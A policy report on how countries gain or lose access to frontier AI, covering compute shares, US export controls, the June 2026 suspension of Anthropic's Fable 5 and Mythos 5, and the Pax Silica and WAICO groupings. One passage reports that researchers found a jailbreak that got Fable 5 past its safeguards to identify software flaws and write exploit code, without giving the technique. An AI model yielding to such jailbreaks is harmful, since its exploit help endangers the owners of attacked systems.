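# Shared or rival development of frontier AI, and the prospects for fair international access

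## What access to a frontier model means and why few countries can build one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write software, analyse documents and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. People, firms and governments in most of the world use these models, and so depend on a few foreign companies and on the two governments that regulate those companies.

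States could organise this dependence in several ways. In a joint project, several governments together own a frontier model and fund and oversee its development. In a bloc, one leading AI power grants access and other benefits to states that join or align with it. Under open release, a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and countries don't have to join a project or bloc to use it. How fair each arrangement is depends on what a country receives, which depends on how developers make and run a model.

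### Training and running a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict text from much of the public internet and other data. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Training uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for months, and the resulting file would fit on a few storage drives.

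Running the finished model, or inference, is a separate expense. Every answer takes chip time, so each country's bill grows with its number of users and the length of their tasks. The cost of developing the model is the same whether a country has one million users or a hundred million. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that proposes a joint project for countries outside the two leading powers, bases much of its case on this difference.

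The cost per user of a model is F/n + c, where F is the cost of developing it, n is the number of users and c is the cost of serving each one. The memo puts the cost of training Grok 4, an American model of 2025, at about $480 million, counting hardware and electricity but not salaries. That is $48 per user if spread over ten million users and 48 cents if spread over a billion. A small country that trained its own model would be near the higher figure, while OpenAI, with around a billion users, is near the lower one.

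F is also much larger than the price of one training run. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute (chips and their running time) about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. In 2024 the share for research and development was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. A country would also need to budget for the failed and exploratory runs that lead up to a successful one.

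F keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A data centre that Amazon built for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The H100 is a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and analysts use it as a common unit for adding up the power of different chips. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if a government took fourteen months to build a data centre matching the current record, the record would have quadrupled by the time it finished.

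Having a model that trails the frontier is far cheaper than having the current best one. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level Epoch AI tracked.

High fixed costs and low serving costs tend to favour a few large producers, and Abecassis and colleagues expect winner-takes-most markets. So far the result has been a small group of developers. At least five American developers run very large numbers of chips and compete for the same customers. Chinese developers have much less income to put into the next model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI.

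### What a country can hold

With hosted access, the usual kind, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers. The customer needs little hardware and shares the fixed cost with every other customer. But the developer can read or store the requests, alter the model, raise the price or stop the service. Its government can also order it to cut off users, as the US government did with foreign users in June 2026.

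With downloaded weights, a country can run a model on its own chips and alter it. It pays nothing towards F and all of c. No one can recall a copy once it is out, although the licence may limit lawful use. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military applications. A developer that publishes its weights this year may also keep the next model to itself.

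A country can also buy a share in a developer, as the company Amazon did when it invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Ownership brings income, information and perhaps a vote. It does not by itself transfer the model's weights abroad or exempt the country from export controls, which bar passing a technology to foreigners without a government licence. A minority shareholder can therefore lose access to the models of a company it partly owns.

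The last possibility is to train a frontier model at home, which requires chips, electricity, data and experienced researchers. Middle powers are countries with a substantial economy or technical base but no frontier developer (the memo's preferred term is "bridge powers"). Training their own model would still leave them dependent on other countries, because in practice they need American-designed chips to get enough compute. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

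### Five tests of fair access

Access is a matter of degree, and "fair" is vague until one says fair in what respect. Five tests make it more exact.

The first test of access is capability, meaning how good the model a country gets is compared with the one that users in the developer's own country have. The second is delay, the time between release at home and arrival abroad. Delay matters more for AI than for most goods because a model that led the field on release can be ordinary a year later. The third is price, which has to include the chips and power a country needs to run the model, since a ministry without a data centre can do little with a free download.

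The fourth test is how easily someone can withdraw access, which depends on who may do it, on what grounds and with how much notice. The fifth is whether the user country has a say in decisions about the model, such as what it will refuse to do, who else may use it and when a service ends. A customer may usually care only about capability, delay and price. The fourth and fifth tests become important when the supplier and the user fall out, but by then it is late to negotiate terms.

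| Level of access | Capability | Delay | Price | Withdrawal | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Best model on sale abroad | From none to several months | Fee for use | Developer or its government, at any time | That of a customer |
| Downloaded weights | Usually behind the best closed models | Until the developer chooses to publish | Little or no fee, plus chips to run the model | Nobody can recall a copy, but new versions may stop | None over the original, wide freedom with the copy |
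| Share in a developer | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the contract grants | Cost of the stake | Home government can still block use | Depends on voting rights |
| Own training | As good as chips, staff and data permit | None | The whole fixed cost | Only through the supply of chips | Full |

No form of access is best on every measure. Hosted access provides more capable models than downloaded weights, but a supplier can withdraw it more easily. The choice between them depends on the use. A firm translating its catalogue can tolerate the risk of losing its supplier, but a hospital system or an air-defence command probably cannot.

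### Where the compute is

According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had AI compute equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had 79,000 combined. The United States therefore had nearly fourteen times as much as those six countries together.

The proportions are more reliable than the totals. The figures come from a public dataset, described in Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, that covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though its compilers think the overall distribution is representative. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, more than the memo's figure for the whole United States. If the dataset also covers 10 to 20 per cent of the other G7 members' chips, they had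 between 400,000 and 800,000 in total, divided among many owners. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers in Epoch's estimates, was using about as many (615,000).

Epoch AI's newest data series, released on October 27, 2026, uses a different method, tracking chips through customs records. Epoch AI calculates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The American lead is still growing. The United States received 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report. Its share of computing power is smaller because Chinese firms rely on weaker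 chips, partly because of American export controls.

Estimates of China's compute are the least certain. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries in Epoch's older dataset as lower bounds because so little about Chinese data centres is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of around two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

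National totals are also a weaker measure of control than they seem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a chip cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent theirs out over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of their data centres are abroad. The largest project in Epoch AI's list of planned sites is a campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati firm G42 is to build and to operate with several American companies. It will count as Emirati compute, but it is unclear whether the Emirates could train a model there against American wishes. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the policies of 47 countries and territories with their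 place in the industry, and concludes that neither a facility nor a company's head office in a country is enough to give its government control.

Model development is even more concentrated. A chart on Dror Poleg's website, based on Epoch's database of notable models with observations up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. Almost no other country trains models at this scale, though the chart covers only the models in that database and leaves out other national investment in AI.

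Use is spread much more widely. OpenAI has a billion users, about three times the population of the United States, so about two-thirds or more of them live in other countries.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues argue that this distribution makes countries without frontier developers choose between two kinds of vulnerability, which they call dependency and weakness.

A country that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on foreign suppliers. The supplying state could copy sensitive data that passes through the models, withhold the best capabilities, or slow or end the service. The developer's choices about what a model should value and refuse would shape every application that local firms build on it. Terms of trade could also worsen, since a customer with no alternative has little bargaining power. Public services are a particular concern in the memo because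 citizens cannot opt out of the tax office or the health service the way a private firm can change its supplier. A government that builds these services on a foreign model therefore exposes everyone to the risk.

A country that holds back from using frontier models becomes weak. Its firms lose ground to competitors with better tools, its laboratories make fewer discoveries, and its armed forces face opponents with stronger cyber weapons. The gap could widen quickly if frontier models speed up the development of their successors.

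The argument is strongest for a country that must choose one policy for every use of AI, but few countries have to. A government can buy hosted access for routine office work and keep downloaded models for services that must survive a cut-off. It can also buy from several developers, which protects it against one company's decision but not against an order from the government that regulates them all. Even according to the memo, open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, may be adequate for many commercial purposes. How much a country is weakened by lacking the newest model depends on the frontier premium, the practical advantage of the best models over cheaper alternatives, which varies considerably by task. The dilemma is hardest to escape where a second-best model is inadequate and a sudden loss of service would be disastrous, as in defending a national network against an attacker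 who has the best model.

American developers in turn depend on Taiwanese factories, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in the supply of semiconductors. A country that controls a scarce part of this supply chain has bargaining power even if it never trains a model.

Few analysts think a middle power can escape the dilemma alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that none can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice. Abecassis and colleagues go further in a memo that compares four strategies (importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion and forming a multinational partnership) and rates the partnership best for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. However, they are also the ones proposing the partnership, and nobody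 has yet built one that could test their ratings. They concede that it would still run on American chips. This dependence is milder than relying on hosted access, because installed chips keep working even if the seller stops selling.

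## How the United States grants and withdraws access

The American government can cut off other countries' access to frontier AI by blocking the sale of chips or the use of hosted models. Congress and the Commerce Department designed the law behind these powers mainly to control goods and technical know-how, but in June 2026 the department used it to cut off access to a hosted model.

### Controls on chips

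Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods and technologies need an export licence. In October 2022 it began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. A year later it tightened the performance limits and extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. The rules also apply to some chips that never enter the United States. TSMC relies on American software and equipment, so selling its chips can require an American licence.

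The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022, six weeks before the public rule, covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China. The department can relax its limits just as quickly. In January 2026 it agreed to consider H200 sales to China case by case, though the H200 is a stronger chip than the H100. The 2018 act exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so a buyer abroad may get little warning and has hardly any way to appeal.

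### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have governed chip sales to every country. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle tier.

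Each middle-tier country had a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. SpaceXAI alone uses about twelve times as many. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. Approved cloud companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could build beyond the cap if they kept no more than 7 per cent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. A middle-tier country could therefore host a large data centre, but a foreign company would usually control it.

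The rule also contained the first American control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies based in the eighteen allies would have been exempt. The rule did not restrict published weights or foreigners' use of hosted models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule burdened American firms and insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. The administration then went back to individual deals. In November 2025, it approved sales to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Middle-tier countries no longer faced a cap, but they lost a published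 rule they could use to judge how many chips they could count on.

### When serving a foreigner counts as an export

Under long-standing US regulations, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can join a project, although the regulations do not treat permanent residents as foreign.

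Treating a foreign national's access as an export makes sense for blueprints and source code, which a person can learn and take home. A user of a hosted model receives only answers, so it was far from obvious that providing them counts as an export. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June 2026 order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warns its clients that checking who logs in may not be enough. If a company's sales software passes requests to a controlled model in the background, a foreign employee who uses it may be receiving an export.

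### Government previews of new models

Ten days before that order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

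The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order names American agencies, states, rural hospitals and local utilities among those who should get better cyber tools, but it does not mention allied governments.

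One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Another preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order's promise of a voluntary system therefore did not protect developers from export controls.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* (Capital Brief), citing the Financial Times, named Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India,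 Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All of these except India and Switzerland had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

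On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

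The government gave few reasons. Lutnick's letter referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no specific details. A later news report, *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026), attributes the administration's approach to fear of misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

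The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

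Anthropic objected on both the facts and the procedure. In its tests, many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also argued that no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

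On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 American companies and institutions that run or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist (2026) noted in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that the administration did not explain in detail how it chose them. Fable 5 stayed blocked for four more days. Officials evidently trusted vetted users more than safeguards on a public product.

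The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own, more detailed list commits it to giving officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work beside government testers, sharing its threat reports before publication and supplying compute for government research. None of the commitments gives customers abroad a right to notice.

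Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users everywhere.

### What the government asked of OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

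Accounts of the government's request differ. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer", with 20 partners at the start. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that officials had asked the company not to release the models publicly. OpenAI's own announcement of 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the request more cautiously, stating that the company began, at the government's request, with a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

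OpenAI's announcement and the executive order make most of the arrangement clear. The government asked OpenAI to start with a small release, which ruled out an immediate public one. OpenAI did not describe the request as an order. It is unclear whether officials could remove a customer from the list. Altman's memo implies that they could, but the announcement says only that they knew the customers' names.

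OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began, following tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted". A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's main product off the market.

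### The trusted-partner idea at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, during the suspension. Delegates discussed a way to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The partners could be countries or companies. The talks were mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, and the sources expected no statement.

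The summit produced nothing conclusive on the subject, according to RUSI. Two weeks later the department lifted the ban, which made an exemption unnecessary. The letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but the beneficiaries were American. Allied countries that belonged to Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, had still been subject to the ban.

Foreign institutions then had to wait for Anthropic and American officials to agree on wider access. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to give more domestic and international partners access. The Emirati technology site tbreak (2026) reported that Anthropic was still doing so on 1 September, when it released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. By then the earlier Mythos 5 had been free of export controls for two months.

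### The rules in late 2026

American sanctions and the companies' own lists of supported countries are now the main limits on access to ordinary versions of the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave China and Russia off their lists, while Anthropic's includes the United Arab Emirates. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused customers whose majority owners come from countries it does not serve. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra by subscription plan in the countries it serves. A business in Brazil or Kenya can therefore generally buy the same public model as one in Texas.

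Versions with fewer safeguards require vetting. In October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for the strongest cyber versions of its models, including Mythos 5.1, and later added Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
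| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The programme's rules list no eligible or barred countries, but they accept CHECK, a British government accreditation for security testers, as evidence of competence, which suggests that foreign firms can qualify. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* likewise describes the model as available to "vetted organizations", whereas its predecessor was restricted to American ones in September.

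The US government takes part in reviewing every application for the top tier. Applicants must show that they have authority to test a critical system and explain what they cannot do with the tier below. A European electricity company would thus have to describe its grid testing in a review that involves a foreign government. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees a breach of its policies.

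Organisations that don't qualify for direct access can get some of the benefit through other products. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and get a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers never prompt the model directly, which makes it much harder to use the model to attack others. This is a promising way to widen access abroad, because it restricts what users can do, whatever their nationality.

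### Security and the reliability of access

There is a strong case for letting the government stop a hosted model quickly. It can reverse a mistaken suspension in days, but it can't undo a cyberattack on a hospital network. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards keep those abilities from the much larger public that uses Fable 5. If someone found a way round all of those safeguards, attackers could do a great deal of harm while officials consulted on a new rule.

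On the evidence available, the June suspension was a poor use of that power. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and officials had to judge a model that was three days old. But weaker models could do the same things, and some of them remained on sale to foreigners throughout. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department then settled for one new classifier and promises of future cooperation.

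Nationality was also a bad proxy for danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the letter did not cover, and a foreign spy can use an account in an American's name. Yet the letter covered security teams in allied countries and the foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. Officials probably chose nationality because export law, which is about foreigners, gave them a power they could use at once.

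The direct loss to allies was modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms abroad are likely to have relied on it, and they could go back to an older model for the nineteen days it was unavailable. The delay over Mythos was more serious because foreign banks, utilities and governments face the same attackers as American ones, and in September they still could not get the newest version for their own defence.

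The suspension may do more damage by changing what governments expect. It proved that allied users "can lose access to a frontier model overnight", as RUSI puts it. RUSI expects more countries to build their own systems or rely on Chinese open-weight models, and points to new European Union proposals on technological sovereignty and a British industrial coalition that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both efforts started before the letter or within days of it, so the suspension cannot have caused them, though it gave their supporters a good argument. Companies can offer only limited reassurance. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services, but customers could be without the service while the case is heard.

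The United States could improve its procedure and keep most of the security benefit. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out when regulators may demand information about a model or test it. The act also allows the European Commission to have a model withdrawn from the European market. An American equivalent could require written reasons for a suspension, set a deadline for reviewing it and let vetted defenders in allied countries keep their access in the meantime.

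## What the American-led and Chinese-led groupings offer their members

The United States and China each lead an international grouping on AI. The American one, Pax Silica, focuses on supply chains, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. The Chinese one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), focuses on training, technical standards and open-source software. Neither government has publicly promised members a right to use a frontier model, although journalists and officials often treat the groupings as rival clubs that a country joins to get AI.

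### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration at the launch: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) lists eleven, including India, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, which probably signed in the following months. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

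Each member contributes something the AI industry needs. According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and South Korea bring chip manufacturing, Australia brings minerals, and Britain and Israel bring specialised chip design. India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals, Sweden makes 5G equipment, and Singapore is a hub for data connections and for American technology firms in Asia. Qatar and the Emirates have energy and a great deal of money. At least three members have promised investment from their sovereign wealth funds.

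The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries differently. It put India, Israel, Singapore and the Emirates in its middle tier, and some of them resented the suggestion that they should stay a generation behind. All four are founding or early members of Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council describes the new approach as more transactional and less concerned with restricting access to frontier AI.

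Two of the most important suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, had not signed when the Atlantic Council wrote, and the coalition evidently needs them more than they need to sign. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government attended the launch summit but chose to remain a non-signatory partner, despite continued American overtures. Taiwan, home to TSMC, was also a non-signatory partner.

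In return, members can hope for investment, factory jobs and a secure place in the supply chain. They also get what the State Department calls "concierge" services, in which officials help them buy American AI products. This help is useful to a ministry that has never negotiated for a data centre, but the seller can still refuse the sale.

Little of this is binding, because Pax Silica rests on a political declaration, not a treaty. A member that lost its supply of chips would have no court or arbitrator to turn to. Firm commitments have to come from separate agreements and investments that members negotiate afterwards. Neither ITIF nor the Atlantic Council describes a council or a voting rule. In practice, the State Department recruits members and, as in October 2026, announces what it expects of them.

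A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, deals more directly with access. ITIF counts 35 countries that had signed it by August 2026 and describes its goals as wider access to AI, more development and use of it, and better digital infrastructure. The statement is separate from the declaration, through which 25 governments have joined an effort to secure supply chains, and a country can sign one without the other.

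### The American AI export programme

The Commerce Department's American AI Export Program is meant to turn such goals into sales. Under it, a consortium of companies offers foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. A country with few specialists of its own would get the model together with the hardware to run it, but it would depend on American suppliers for every part of the system.

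Foreign firms still appear to be ineligible to join these consortia, according to the Atlantic Council, although some companies recommended admitting trusted foreign vendors when the department asked for comments. A Swedish maker of network equipment might be based in a Pax Silica country and supply American data centres, yet be unable to join the group that sells the finished system to a third country. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, announced a National Champions Initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American system, but the department's guidance for the export programme, published the next month, did not mention it.

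Membership of Pax Silica helps a country become a customer but does not entitle it to the product. The clearest evidence is the June 2026 suspension, which applied to users in member countries as well as all other foreigners. When Anthropic vets applicants for its strongest cyber models, it assesses the organisation and does not refer to Pax Silica.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, building on the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories, and describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

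Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37. Sixteen are in Asia (where SESEC counts Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None of them is among the eleven early members of Pax Silica. India and the Emirates did not join, although most other members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, did.

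WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica. Any state may join. Member states sit on a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit observers, including non-member countries and other international organisations.

The Chinese government has said much less about votes and money. 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese state television report, mentions that the agreement covers decision-making procedures but does not describe them. It says that members will respect sovereign equality and build the organisation through consultation, which would fit either equal votes or consensus. With equal votes and a simple majority, the thirteen African members would hold about a third of the votes and, with some allies, could outvote China. Under consensus, any member could block a decision, whether China or a small state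 such as Lesotho.

Funding may matter more than either. If members pay according to the size of their economies, or if the host covers the costs, China will pay for most of the staff and courses. Council members can vote as equals for a training programme in Nairobi, but the country that finances it will have a large influence on what it teaches.

Once in force, the agreement will bind only the members that have ratified or formally accepted it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, nearly four months after the ceremony, and a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). The organisation has yet to deliver a service to its members.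 The spokesman, quoted by 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, still spoke of preparing it and moving it towards real operation.

### What WAICO promises on training, open models and compute

Training is the firmest part of WAICO's offer. According to the state television report, its first priority is to help developing countries build their own abilities through courses, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It is also to match countries that need AI products with those that supply them, a role similar to the American concierge service. Its third task is to support the United Nations' work on AI. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds two technical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising standards and making sure different countries'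 systems work together.

Members of the Chinese-led grouping are to "encourage" the joint building of open-source ecosystems, but this does not oblige any Chinese company to publish its weights, or to keep publishing them as its models improve. The provision also adds little, because countries can already use China's open-weight models, its most valuable contribution to their AI, without joining. Anyone can download them, whether in Pakistan, which joined, or in Japan, which did not.

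Compute is the largest gap. The official accounts include a promise to make AI technologies and services more accessible, but no figures for chips, computing time or money. China is poorly placed to share compute because its own developers are short of chips. A member without a data centre could finish a WAICO course with trained engineers and a free model, but no hardware to run the model on.

WAICO membership requires little in return. According to the same television report, joining will not affect governments' cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on their AI development. Members give China diplomatic support and perhaps an easier market for Chinese products, but they do not have to give up American products.

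### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan tested how far a country can work with both groupings. It has about 21 million people, borders both Russia and China, and has the critical minerals and cheap electricity that the AI industry wants. In late June 2026 its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed an American-led agreement in Washington. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

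Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the first signature as joining Pax Silica. But according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), Madiyev signed the "AI Opportunity Partnership", which Astana TV's *Қазақстан AI Opportunity Partnership бастамасына қосылды* (2026) describes as a joint statement on trusted partnership in AI, technological progress and economic security. That sounds like the document with 35 signatories, not the Pax Silica declaration with 25, so Kazakhstan may have endorsed the American goals for spreading AI without formally joining the supply-chain coalition.

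News of Kazakhstan's trusted partnership came out on 26 June, an awkward time for the United States because it was still blocking every foreigner from Anthropic's newest models.

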